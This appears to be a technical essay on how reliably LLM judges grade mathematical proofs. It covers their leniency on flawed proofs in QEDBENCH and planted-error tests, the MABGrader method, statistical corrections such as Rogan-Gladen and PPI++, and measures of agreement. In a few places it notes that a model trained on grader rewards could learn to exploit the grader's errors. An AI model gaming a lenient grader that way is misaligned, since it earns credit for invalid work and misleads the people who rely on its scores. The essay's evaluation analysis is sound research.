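The strangest grades in *QEDBENCH* went to solvers that ran out of time and returned only the problem statement and an error message. The experts gave these solutions 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5, in one case "only for including the correct problem context and formatting". It also gave 0.25 to a sound-looking proof of a theorem it had identified as unrelated to the problem. On a problem that asked for a function in L^p but in no other L^q, it gave half marks after pointing out that the proposed function failed for every q below p.

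None of those scores reaches the pass mark, so they inflate averages but don't change pass rates. They would matter more in training, where a model could learn that an empty answer gets some credit. The more serious cases involve problems that were themselves wrong, such as an algebra problem that asked for a proof of a false statement. One solver "proved" it by claiming that every ideal in the ring of polynomials in two variables has a single generator, which is false because the ideal generated by x and y does not. The experts gave 0 to submissions that treated the statement as true, while nearly all of the automated graders gave them 0.9.

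In another problem, solvers had to show that a network has a unique minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all its points, exactly when two conditions hold. One of the conditions isn't necessary, and some solvers said so and gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 marked the counterexample as valid but took off a quarter of the credit because the solver had not proved the statement as given.

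The instructions partly explain this failure. Under the published prompt, the grader must grade exclusively by the rubric, and it receives the rubric and the solution to be graded but no reference solution. A rubric for a false statement can hardly describe a correct answer. The experts also worked from rubrics, but they noticed the flaw. This is one of the better arguments for keeping them involved, since a new benchmark is quite likely to contain a few bad problems and nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

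Even with good materials, graders can go wrong in a related way. Ospanov and colleagues planted an error in a solution to a problem about sharing out cupcakes arranged in a circle. The solution links people to single cupcakes, where the argument needs groups of neighbouring cupcakes, and then applies Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, to the wrong network. The first step invalidates everything after it, and the experts gave the solution 0. Gemini 3 Pro Preview spotted the wrong definition and deducted the points for that item of the marking scheme, but gave full credit for the two later items, which depend on the definition. Its most frequent score in 16 runs was 6 out of 7.

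A marking scheme breaks a proof into items, and a grader can fail by treating those items as independent. With a marking scheme, Kimi K2.5 gave 7 in all 16 runs to a solution that the experts had scored 0, but it averaged below 1 on the same solution without one. Reference material is still the most useful addition for most graders, but a weak model can end up checking the outline of a proof and skipping the argument.

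Some AI judges appear to give slightly higher scores to proofs that use more LaTeX, the code in which mathematicians typeset formulas. *QEDBENCH* found a correlation between the density of LaTeX in a proof and its score of 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick. For GPT-5.2 Pro it was −0.036, which could easily be chance. If the correlation arose only because better proofs contain more formulas, GPT-5.2 Pro should have shown it too, since its scores followed the experts' most closely. The effect therefore looks real but small. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores, far too little to explain why Llama 4 Maverick passed three quarters of the flawed proofs.

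A grader might also favour proofs by models from its own family. The team tested for this with a regression that controlled for the experts' score, the grader's general strictness and the proof's difficulty. Gemini gave its own family an extra 0.033. The effects for Claude, GPT and DeepSeek were all slightly negative, the largest being −0.014. Self-preference is a minor worry in this setting.

### What stricter instructions change

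Telling a generous grader to be strict may not make it more accurate. *QEDBENCH* used a second rubric for every problem, which confined the solver to the methods of the relevant course and penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. With this rubric, GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and its mean absolute error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. *QEDBENCH* concludes that graders are insensitive to rubrics, and that their built-in standard for a good proof overrides the instructions in the prompt.

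That conclusion goes too far. The experts scored the proofs only once, with the more permissive rubric. A grader that obeyed the stricter one perfectly would have moved away from their scores, so a slightly lower correlation is no sign of disobedience. The error rates are more informative:

| Grader | Flawed proofs passed, permissive → strict | Sound proofs failed, permissive → strict | Youden's J, permissive → strict |
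|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% → 34.4% | about 9% → 11.0% | 0.53 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% → 35.1% | 12.3% → 16.1% | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% → 72.1% | about 2% → 3.4% | 0.23 → 0.25 |

All three graders became stricter, failing more flawed proofs but also more sound ones, and their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. Ma and colleagues' strict prompt had much the same effect on olympiad proofs. Instructions can move a grader's threshold, which is worth doing when the threshold is in the wrong place, but they don't seem to improve its mathematical judgement.

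Two other features of the test might have handicapped the graders. They had to choose from a six-step scale, and they had to give a score before writing any explanation, which is a real disadvantage for a model that does not reason before it answers. The team tried a plain pass-or-fail prompt and found the same pattern of leniency. In separate runs where the graders could write out an analysis, they often identified a substantial flaw and then gave a passing or overly generous score. This finding comes from reading the logs, not from measuring an error rate, but it fits the case of the L^p function, where GPT-5.2 Pro found the flaw but misjudged how many points to deduct for it.

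Training changes a grader more than prompting does, but in one experiment it removed nearly all of a model's bias and still left its agreement with the experts poor. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in correct solutions to problems from four competitions, with a target score for each solution, and trained two Qwen3.5 models on the results. On the human-made test set, the smaller model gave 3.23 points too many before training and 0.27 too many after. Its agreement with the experts, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, rose from 0.02 to 0.35, or to 0.23 when the training data contained nothing from the six test problems.

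### Making a model defend every score

In MABGrader, a method from Ospanov and colleagues, a model defends every possible score. This works better than asking for a score directly because the model has to argue for a low score, which it would otherwise never consider. On the cupcake problem, the model defended a 0 by arguing that a valid theorem applied to a broken network earns nothing. To defend a 6, it had to claim that the solver had quietly corrected the definition later, which the text didn't support. MABGrader chose 0. Compared with a majority vote of 16 ordinary runs, it cut Gemini 3 Pro Preview's bias from +1.38 to +0.34 and its mean absolute error from 1.68 to 1.28 over the whole test set.

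Nearly all of the method's improvement over ordinary grading comes from the defences and their ratings. With Qwen3.5-27B, ordinary grading gave a kappa of 0.30. Rating the defence of every score once gave 0.40, rating each defence five times gave 0.56, and the full method gave 0.57. The bandit algorithm in the method's name reduces the number of ratings from 40 to 16.

Some of the gain also comes from a preference for lower scores. In one solution, the planted error was a wrong index in a sum. The experts gave it 5. All 16 ordinary runs gave it 7, and one of them dismissed the error as a transcription slip. MABGrader rated the defences of 5 and 7 equally convincing and picked 5 because, in the paper's account of the case, it resolves ties in favour of the lower score. The formal description of the algorithm, however, has it resolve ties at random. A preference for lower scores helps when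 the grader is too generous, but it can also push scores too low. Qwen3.5-27B went from giving almost two points too many to giving one point too few.

### What six problems can show

Averaging DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 16 scores under a different prompt raised the best kappa in the planted-error test from 0.66 to 0.69, still below the 0.70 that Ospanov and colleagues consider the minimum for an automated grader.

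The test set of 48 solutions is large enough to show that Gemini 3 Pro Preview grades too generously, but too small to rank graders whose correlations with the experts are close. Gemini's single-run scores were 1.35 points too high on average, and its errors had a standard deviation of about 2.1. The standard error of the average is then about 0.3, so chance is unlikely to explain the generosity. In a single run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the experts', with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.80, even if one treats all 48 solutions as independent. They are not really independent, because they are variations on six official solutions, and a model that misunderstands one problem may misgrade every solution to it. Differences of 0.05 or 0.1 between graders are therefore very weak evidence that one is better. The comparison also slightly favors MABGrader,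 since the researchers used the same test set to choose the setting that controls how widely it explores.

The test also doesn't measure how often graders fail on ordinary proofs. Ospanov and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B on the olympiad proofs that Ma and colleagues had collected, again with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Its kappa was 0.80 on those proofs, compared with 0.36 on the planted errors. Ordinary failed proofs are often obvious failures, so a grader can reach a high kappa by separating them from complete solutions, and most of the agreement disappears when they are removed.

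I expect planted errors to become more relevant as solvers improve, though the evidence so far is suggestive at best. On the analysis problems in *QEDBENCH*, solvers often had a high average score but a noticeably lower pass rate, because many of their proofs were nearly right but contained a subtle gap, such as confusing uniform with pointwise convergence. These proofs are much more like those in the planted-error set than like a hopeless attempt at an olympiad problem.

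### Would a newer grader do better?

Defenders of automated grading can fairly reply that these tests used old models. The graders in *QEDBENCH* date from 2025 or earlier, and those in the planted-error test date from spring 2026 or earlier.

Some evidence supports the reply. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the more accurate judges were also less affected by irrelevant features. A measure of how much harmless padding influenced the verdict fell from 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. But MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

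In the mathematical tests, newer and stronger models were not reliably better graders. GPT-5.2 Pro came out a year after the first release of DeepSeek-V3, but its Youden's J was only 0.05 higher. On the planted errors, the average of 16 scores by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from an earlier generation, reached a kappa of 0.68, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 0.49. Given the size of the test set, the order of those two could be due to chance, but it is not what we would expect if skill at solving problems translated directly into skill at grading them.

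Better solvers make a lenient grader look better even when the grader hasn't changed. *GTBench* (2026) compared an automated grader with experts on graduate-level graph theory. The two nearly agreed only on GPT-5's proofs, marking 82% and 81% correct. A strong solver produces fewer flawed proofs that the grader could pass by mistake. The grader also seemed to have trouble with subtle errors in definitions, which it classified as choosing the wrong algorithm.

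Evidence on the latest models comes mostly from subjects other than mathematics. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can find faulty items in collections of paired sentences, one grammatical and one not. In one collection, human judges did not support the official label for 5.5% of the pairs. A panel of models agreed with the humans on 94.9% of the pairs, but approving every pair would have given about 94.5% agreement. The panel caught only 11% of the faulty pairs. GPT-6 Luna, which rated each sentence separately, caught 38%, but only 9% of the pairs it flagged were faulty. Judging sentences is very different from checking proofs, so these results are weak evidence of how well GPT-6 Luna would grade mathematics, but they do show that a recent model can still be poor at finding faults.

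The question is easy to settle for university-level proofs because the *QEDBENCH* proofs and expert scores are public. Anyone can run a current model on them, with a reference solution added, and report how often it passes flawed proofs and fails sound ones in each field. If the model passed fewer than 10% of the flawed proofs while failing no more of the sound ones than GPT-5.2 Pro did, the claim that graders are too lenient to trust would lose most of its support. If it still passed a third of the flawed proofs, waiting for better models would look like a poor plan.

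## The case for using an imperfect grader and correcting its errors

An automated grader that makes mistakes can still be used to estimate what share of proofs are correct, as long as someone has measured how often it makes each kind of mistake. Health services can use a screening test in the same way to estimate how common a disease is, even though the test misses some patients and flags some healthy people. This view is compatible with nearly everything in the case against graders, including the finding that a good one passes more than a third of flawed proofs. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a paper about search results, proposes to "accept that LLM judges are biased and correct for the bias statistically".

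Uncorrected marks can mislead. *MathNet* (2026) compared graders with experts on 35 olympiad problems. The experts gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 46.8%, while four automated graders gave it 31.4%, 38.7%, 41.6% and 72.2%. Averaging the four graders' scores did not reliably correct their errors. The average for Claude Opus 4.5 was 46.0%, close to the experts' score, but for a set of GPT-5's solutions it was 87.1%, compared with the experts' 76.8%.

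### From the raw pass rate to the true one

Suppose that a share θ of a model's proofs is truly correct. Write q1 for the grader's sensitivity and q0 for its specificity. The grader passes a share q1 of the correct proofs and a share 1 − q0 of the incorrect ones, so apart from chance variation its raw pass rate is

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Subtracting θ from both sides gives the bias:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1)

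The first term on the right counts the wrong passes, which dominate for weak models, and the second counts the wrong fails, which can dominate for strong ones. The two terms cancel when θ = (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1).

*QEDBENCH* reports rates for DeepSeek-V3 of q1 = 0.877 and q0 = 0.604. At these rates the crossing point is 76%, and the grader overrates every model whose true pass rate is lower. A model that never wrote a correct proof would still get a raw pass rate of 39.6%, and a perfect model would get only 87.7%.

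Solving the first equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Its denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.481 here. The correction changes a raw pass rate of 50% to about 22%, 72.2% to about 68%, and 85% to about 94%. DeepSeek-V3's actual raw pass rate is 72.2%, and its corrected value matches the experts' 67.7%. This match is not evidence for the method, because the error rates came from the same proofs.

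Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the inputs. With this grader, a one-point error in the raw pass rate becomes an error of about two points in the estimate. As Fiedler points out, epidemiologists knew by 2003 that the corrected figure can have a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected one.

The formula can give impossible estimates. With these error rates, a raw pass rate below 39.6% gives a negative estimate, and one above 87.7% gives an estimate over 100%. An estimate slightly outside the range of 0 to 100% may be due to chance, and Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at 0 and 1. An estimate far outside that range suggests that the error rates don't apply to the proofs being graded.

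*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested judges that choose the better of two answers, and 30 of its 35 corrected values came out above 100%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the calibration has broken down. But the problem seems to be that the judges' accuracy was used as p in the Rogan-Gladen formula, where p is the share of items that a test marks positive, not the share it gets right. If a judge is right 80% of the time whichever answer comes first, then q0 and q1 are both 0.8, and using 0.8 for p as well gives 0.6/0.6, or 100%. Any judge with equal error rates would also score 100%. The result is a warning about misusing the formula and provides little evidence about correcting pass rates.

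### Starting from the experts' scores

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) works in the opposite direction. It starts from the experts' average on a small sample and uses the grader only to adjust it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improved the original method by letting the size of the adjustment depend on how good the grader is. For a pass rate, PPI++ works as follows:

1. Experts score a random sample of the proofs. Their pass rate is the starting estimate.
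2. The grader scores the same sample.
3. The grader scores all the other proofs.
4. Take the grader's pass rate on the other proofs, subtract its pass rate on the sample, multiply the difference by a weight λ, and add the result to the experts' pass rate.

The difference in step 4 indicates whether the sample was unusually good or bad. If the grader scores too high, it does so on both sets, so the excess cancels out. With λ = 0 the method does not use the grader's scores, and with λ = 1 it is the original PPI.

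Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the best weight for pass-or-fail marks. If the experts scored m proofs and the grader alone scored another n, it equals

λ = n/(n + m) × (share of passed proofs that are correct − share of failed proofs that are correct)

The invented set of 200 proofs from earlier can serve as the sample. The experts passed 40% of them and the grader passed 51%. Of the 102 proofs that the grader passed, 72 were correct (71%), and of the 98 that it failed, 8 were correct (8%). If the grader then passes 54% of another 2,000 proofs by the same model, the best weight is 0.91 × 0.62, or about 0.57. The estimated share of correct proofs is 40% + 0.57 × (54% − 51%), or 41.7%.

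On the same numbers, the original PPI gives 43% and the Rogan-Gladen estimate gives 44.6%. The grader passed a smaller share of the sample than of the other proofs. This may be because a smaller share of the sample was correct, or because the grader happened to fail more of the proofs in it. PPI++ allows for both possibilities, so it makes a smaller adjustment.

PPI++ also handles partial credit without a change to its formula, because the formula can average scores from 0 to 7. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is harder to extend to partial credit, because it needs an eight-by-eight table with the probability of each grader score for each expert score. Lee and colleagues simulated the correction on a six-grade scale, with 1,000 items and a calibration set of 200. For one middle grade, the correction moved the estimated count from 312 to 265, much closer to the true count of 250. For the neighbouring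 grade, it moved the estimate from 322 to 280, which was almost as far from the true count of 300.

### What has to stay the same

Each method relies on something being the same in the calibration set and in the proofs that only the grader has scored. Lee and colleagues argue that this is the main reason to prefer the Rogan-Gladen estimate, although it is less precise. The table applies each method to a new model that gets 90% of its proofs right. The calibration set is the 200 invented proofs, of which only 40% were correct. The grader has the same error rates for both models and passes 83.5% of the new model's proofs.

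| Method | What must stay the same | Estimate (true value 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' pass rate alone | The share of correct proofs | 40% |
| Original PPI | The grader's average error | 72.5% |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.57 | The whole mix of proofs and errors | 58% |
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 90% |

PPI++ does worse here than the raw pass rate. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where 50% of the new items were correct and the share of correct items in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased across that range.

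The comparison is somewhat unfair to PPI++, which is meant for a random sample of the proofs being measured. With such a sample, its estimate of the overall average is unbiased however the grader's errors are distributed, even if the grader scores too high in combinatorics and too low in complex analysis. For averages, this largely answers the complaint that graders' errors are too systematic to trust, but experts have to score a new sample for every model.

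The Rogan-Gladen estimate avoids that cost only if the error rates are constant, and *MathNet* gives some reason to doubt that they are. A grader with fixed error rates multiplies the gap between two solvers by J, so it cannot widen that gap. The experts' scores for solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 were 30 points apart, but three of the four graders put them 43 to 52 points apart. With only 35 problems, chance could explain part of the excess, but the pattern is also what we would expect if the graders were more lenient with GPT-5 or stricter with Claude. Whether error rates carry over from one model to another therefore needs to be tested separately.

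The choice of calibration set also matters. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which estimates how much content on a platform breaks its rules, points out that the correction is exact when the error rates are known. But if harder items get more weight in the final figure and the calibration set was chosen for convenience, the measured error rates will be wrong for correcting that figure. In mathematics, a calibration set full of easy algebra could make a grader look stricter than it is on combinatorics.

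A natural remedy is to correct each group separately and then combine the results. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this for short and long answers, and one could do the same for fields of mathematics. But this leaves fewer expert scores for estimating each group's error rates.

### When a grader adds anything to the experts' scores

If experts have to score a sample anyway, why not just report their average? Lee and colleagues address this question in a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their answer is less favourable to automated graders than the paper's title might suggest.

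Their main test used Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the researchers used 10% of the human votes to correct its verdicts. Over 100 random splits, this reduced the average bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. Elsewhere in the paper, the correction also helped recover the right ranking when the raw verdicts had distorted it.

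But a less biased estimate can still be less precise than the experts' average. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate has the lower variance, assuming unlimited free automated grading. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must be above about 0.71, and a grader just above that threshold helps only for models with a true pass rate near 50%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

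The graders in *QEDBENCH* are also too inaccurate for the Rogan-Gladen correction to help. With GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates and the experts' overall pass rate, the corrected estimate would have about twice the variance of the experts' average on the same calibration set. Someone with 100 expert scores for one model's proofs would get a more precise estimate by averaging those scores and ignoring the grader.

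PPI++ largely avoids this problem because it can reduce λ towards zero when the grader is poor. Chen and colleagues proved that even the original PPI has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate in large samples, unless the grader is perfect. On Chatbot Arena data, their Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly three times as wide as those from PPI++ and covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

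The benefit of PPI++ depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's marks and the experts'. With unlimited automated grading, PPI++ reduces the variance of the experts' average by a fraction equal to ρ². Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The published rates in *QEDBENCH* imply a ρ² for pass-or-fail marks of about 0.32 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 0.13 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2 Pro does better on partial credit, where its correlation of 0.69 with the experts gives a ρ² of 0.48. It would therefore be a reasonable aid for estimating a model's average score on these problems but a marginal one for estimating its pass rate.

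Arawjo also warns that good agreement with humans does not justify skipping the correction. In simulations, statistical tests on raw judge scores produced too many false findings, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One plausible reason is that a consistent judge's scores contain little random noise, so a small bias is more likely to produce a statistically significant difference between two models.

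These methods have a sound mathematical basis, but most of the practical evidence comes from chat preferences and content moderation. Researchers could test them on proofs without new grading. They could hide most of the *QEDBENCH* expert scores for each solver, use each method to estimate the solver's pass rate from the remaining scores, and see which estimate came closest to the pass rate from all the expert scores.

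### Limiting the error rates when expert scores are scarce

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more out of a small calibration set by estimating the true pass rate and both error rates together. For the invented example, where the grader passed 1,080 of the 2,000 other proofs and failed 920, the method looks for the values of θ, q1 and q0 that maximise

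72·log(θq1) + 8·log(θ(1 − q1)) + 30·log((1 − θ)(1 − q0)) + 90·log((1 − θ)q0) + 1080·log(p) + 920·log(1 − p)

where p is the raw pass rate implied by those values. The first four terms measure how well the values fit the proofs that both the experts and the grader scored. The last two measure how well they fit the proofs that only the grader scored.

Without limits on the error rates, this is ordinary maximum likelihood, which Chen and colleagues show is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. Shen and colleagues add a new constraint that keeps each estimated error rate within a 75% credible interval computed from the calibration set. In the example, sensitivity would have to stay between roughly 85% and 93%, and specificity between roughly 70% and 79%.

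The constraint makes the estimate less variable but can bias it, since a 75% interval will miss the true rate about a quarter of the time. The reduction in variability can outweigh the bias when there are few expert scores, but as more are added, the bias from a wrong constraint would remain while the other methods kept improving. The intervals also narrow as scores accumulate, which limits this bias.

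On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the other methods that did not group the data. A version that grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. These reductions correspond to a typical error about 5% and 16% smaller. The grouping therefore seems to matter more than the constraint, which fits the evidence that a grader's error rates vary with the kind of proof. One weakness is that the method uses the same expert scores to set the limits and to fit the model, which the paper's theory does not cover.

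### Testing whether a model clears a threshold

Sometimes evaluators only need to know whether a model is good enough. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that limits the risk of approving a model that should have failed.

Suppose a model must get fewer than 40% of its proofs wrong, and we use the grader from the invented table, which fails 75% of incorrect proofs and 10% of correct ones. If the model got exactly 40% wrong, the grader would fail 36% of its proofs (0.75 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60), so the threshold for the grader's marks should be 36%. Anyone who used 40% as the threshold could approve a model that gets as many as 46% of its proofs wrong.

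The test then lowers the threshold further to allow for chance. Write a for the permitted failure rate (0.40), a′ for the converted one (0.36), n for the number of proofs that only the grader scored, and m0 and m1 for the numbers of incorrect and correct proofs in the calibration set. To keep the risk of a wrong approval near 5%, the cut-off is

a′ − 1.645·√( a′(1 − a′)/n + a²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + (1 − a)²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 )

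The first term under the root covers chance in the grader's marks on the new proofs, and the other two cover uncertainty about its error rates. With 2,000 new proofs and the calibration set of 200, the cut-off is about 31.4%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 33%. If the error rates were known exactly, the last two terms would be zero and the cut-off would rise to 34.2%, or a true failure rate of 37%. A model that gets 35% of its proofs wrong would then usually pass, but with only 200 calibration proofs it usually would not. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the error rates the "oracle gap".

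In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the test kept wrong approvals at about the intended 5%. It approved good models more often than a test based on expert scores alone, but only when the judge was accurate enough. Tests based on PPI usually did better. Feng and colleagues accept this disadvantage because their method makes the judge's error rates explicit, which helps in choosing a judge. They add that the judge should be chosen on separate data, since picking the one that looks best on the calibration set raises the risk of a wrong approval.

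The 5% limit is also approximate. The theorem behind it adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow, so the true risk can exceed 5% with a very small calibration set.

### The meaning of a single grade

The most serious objection to these methods is that they all correct only averages. A better estimate of the class's pass rate doesn't help a student whose valid proof was marked wrong. The methods also don't help pick the best of 16 proofs, because a correction that treats all the proofs alike leaves their order unchanged. When a grader's marks are used as rewards in training, a model that has learned to exploit the grader's errors is still rewarded for invalid proofs that the grader accepts.

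The error rates do give the probability that a given mark is right, which Chen and colleagues derive from Bayes' rule. A proof is correct with probability θ·q1/p if the grader passed it and θ(1 − q1)/(1 − p) if the grader failed it. The table gives the results for the three raw pass rates from the DeepSeek-V3 example.

| Raw pass rate | Estimated true pass rate | Passed proofs that are correct | Failed proofs that are correct |
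|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 38% | 5% |
| 72.2% | 68% | 82% | 30% |
| 85% | 94% | 97% | 77% |

An expert can use these probabilities to decide where to look for wrong marks. Out of 100 proofs by the strongest solver, the grader would fail 15, of which about 12 would be correct, and would pass about two incorrect ones. An expert who reread only the 15 failed proofs could fix about 12 of the 14 mistakes. For the weakest solver, the expert would have to reread the 50 passed proofs instead, and would find about 31 that should have failed.

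## Which measure of agreement shows that a grader works

Supporters of the three positions disagree partly because they quote different statistics. Optimists point to correlations and small average errors, and sceptics point to leniency rates. People who want to correct a grader's errors mostly care whether the corrected pass rate is right on average, and they can accept a fairly high leniency rate. All of these figures can be true of the same grader, so saying that it "agrees with experts" means little without naming the measure and what the marks are for.

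### Nine measures

The table gives the formulas for nine common measures, where g is the grader's score for a proof, e is the expert's and n is the number of proofs. It also shows the value of each measure for an invented grader that always gives two points too many. The experts' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 5, so the grader's run from 2 to 7.

| Measure | Formula | Value for the generous grader | Main use |
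|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement (a) | Share of proofs with g = e | 0% | Single proofs |
| Cohen's kappa | (a − c)/(1 − c) | −0.13 | Single proofs |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 1 − M/S | 0.59 | Single proofs with partial credit |
| Pearson correlation (r) | Σ(g − ḡ)(e − ē) / √(Σ(g − ḡ)² · Σ(e − ē)²) | 1 | Ranking models |
| Kendall's tau-b | (C − D)/√((C + D + Tg)(C + D + Te)) | 1 | Ranking models or proofs |
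| Intraclass correlation | P/(P + B + R) | 0.59 | Single proofs with partial credit |
| Mean absolute error | Σ\|g − e\|/n | 2 | Single proofs |
| Share within one point | Share of proofs with \|g − e\| ≤ 1 | 0% | Single proofs |
| Bias | Σ(g − e)/n | +2 | Success rates |

In Cohen's kappa, c is the agreement expected by chance. It equals the share of proofs that the experts give a certain score times the share that the grader gives that score, summed over all the scores.

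In quadratic weighted kappa, M is the average of (g − e)², and S is what that average would be if someone shuffled the grader's scores among the proofs. Squaring makes a six-point disagreement count 36 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Kendall's tau is based on pairs of proofs. C is the number of pairs that the grader and the expert put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tg is the number of pairs tied only in the grader's scores, and Te is the number tied only in the expert's scores.

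The intraclass correlation splits the variance of the scores into three parts: real differences between proofs (P), a difference between the grader's average and the experts' (B), and everything else (R). Some researchers use a version that leaves out B. The generous grader would score 1 on that version, so a paper needs to state which version it used.

The generous grader ranks proofs perfectly and would rank models perfectly too. But if 6 points is a pass, the experts pass none of these proofs and the grader passes a third of them. Its scores could be used to choose the best of 16 proofs, but they would need correcting before they could be used to count how many are correct.

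Quadratic weighted kappa has a second formula that makes its relation to the correlation clear. If G and E are the standard deviations of the grader's and the experts' scores and b is the bias, then

quadratic weighted kappa = 2rGE/(G² + E² + b²)

This coefficient equals r when the grader's and the experts' scores have the same average and spread. Any difference in either brings it closer to zero. In large samples, it has the same value as the intraclass correlation in the table.

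The ranking of real graders also depends on the measure. Ma and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau among the three proofs of each problem. When the graders had a reference solution and a marking scheme, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher tau than o3 (0.529 against 0.502), although its mean absolute error was much larger (1.34 against 0.96). Each problem has only three pairs of proofs, so small differences in tau may be due to chance. Still, GPT-4o ordered the proofs almost as well as o3, with a tau of 0.479, although its error of 2.20 was more than twice as large.

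The choice of measure affects design decisions too. The strict prompt made Gemini's scores more accurate but lowered its tau to 0.475. Removing the reference solution and leaving only the marking scheme cut the error to 1.14 and the tau to 0.488. Both changes make sense for getting accurate scores but may be mistakes for picking the best proof.

The best way to combine repeated runs also depends on the measure. The median of five o3 runs had a lower mean absolute error than the mean, but the mean had a higher tau (0.578 against 0.540), probably in part because it breaks ties. ProofGrader uses the median even when it selects proofs, where the mean might have done slightly better.

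### When errors cancel

For pass-or-fail marks, the most tempting shortcut is to compare pass rates. This flatters DeepSeek-V3, whose errors on *QEDBENCH* partly cancel. Scaled to 1,000 proofs, its published error rates give this table:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say sound | 594 | 83 | 677 |
| Experts say flawed | 128 | 195 | 323 |
| Total | 722 | 278 | 1,000 |

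The two pass totals differ by only 45 proofs, but the grader is wrong about 211.

Its accuracy is (594 + 195)/1,000, or 78.9%, which sounds respectable until one works out what chance would give. Two graders who passed 67.7% and 72.2% of the proofs at random would agree on

0.677 × 0.722 + 0.323 × 0.278 = 0.579

of them. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.789 − 0.579)/(1 − 0.579), or about 0.50. DeepSeek-V3 gets about half of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

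The next table compares it with two other graders from the same benchmark and with one that passes everything without reading it. The accuracies and kappas are calculated from the published rates.

| Grader | Pass rate minus experts' pass rate | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | +32.3 points | 68% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +22.5 points | 74% | 0.28 | 0.23 |
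| DeepSeek-V3 | +4.5 points | 79% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | +6.4 points | 82% | 0.56 | 0.53 |

DeepSeek-V3 beats GPT-5.2 Pro on pass rates but loses to it in every other column. The accuracy column also makes Llama 4 Maverick look much better than it is, since reading the proofs raised its accuracy by only six points.

Like plain agreement, kappa depends on the share of proofs that are sound. If DeepSeek-V3 kept the same error rates on a set where 90% of the proofs were sound, its accuracy would rise to 85% and its kappa would fall to 0.37, while J would stay at 0.48. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between benchmarks with different shares of sound proofs.

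*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (1 + J)/2, so it contains the same information as J. For DeepSeek-V3 it would be 74%. The paper also reports self-consistency, which is how often a grader gives the same verdict when it judges a proof again. Self-consistency is useful to know, but it doesn't measure correctness, since a grader that passes every proof is perfectly consistent.

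The pass mark also matters. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* counts only proofs with 7 points as correct in its main results. When it also counted proofs with 6 points, both balanced accuracy and self-consistency changed for most of the models. Passing a proof with one tiny slip is an error under the stricter rule but not under the looser one, so error rates are hard to interpret without knowing the pass mark.

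Average error, like accuracy, should be compared with a baseline. The experts' average score in *QEDBENCH* was 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a grader that gave every proof full marks would have had a mean absolute error of only 0.205. The paper describes GPT-5.2 Pro's error of 0.13 as high baseline reliability, but that is only a little over a third lower.

### Why correlations above 0.9 can go with 54% accuracy

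The largest apparent contradiction in the evidence comes from a single paper by Luong and colleagues, who built both ProofAutoGrader and IMO-GradingBench, a test of grading individual proofs. ProofAutoGrader's average scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 and 0.93, but no model got more than 54.0% of the grades right on IMO-GradingBench.

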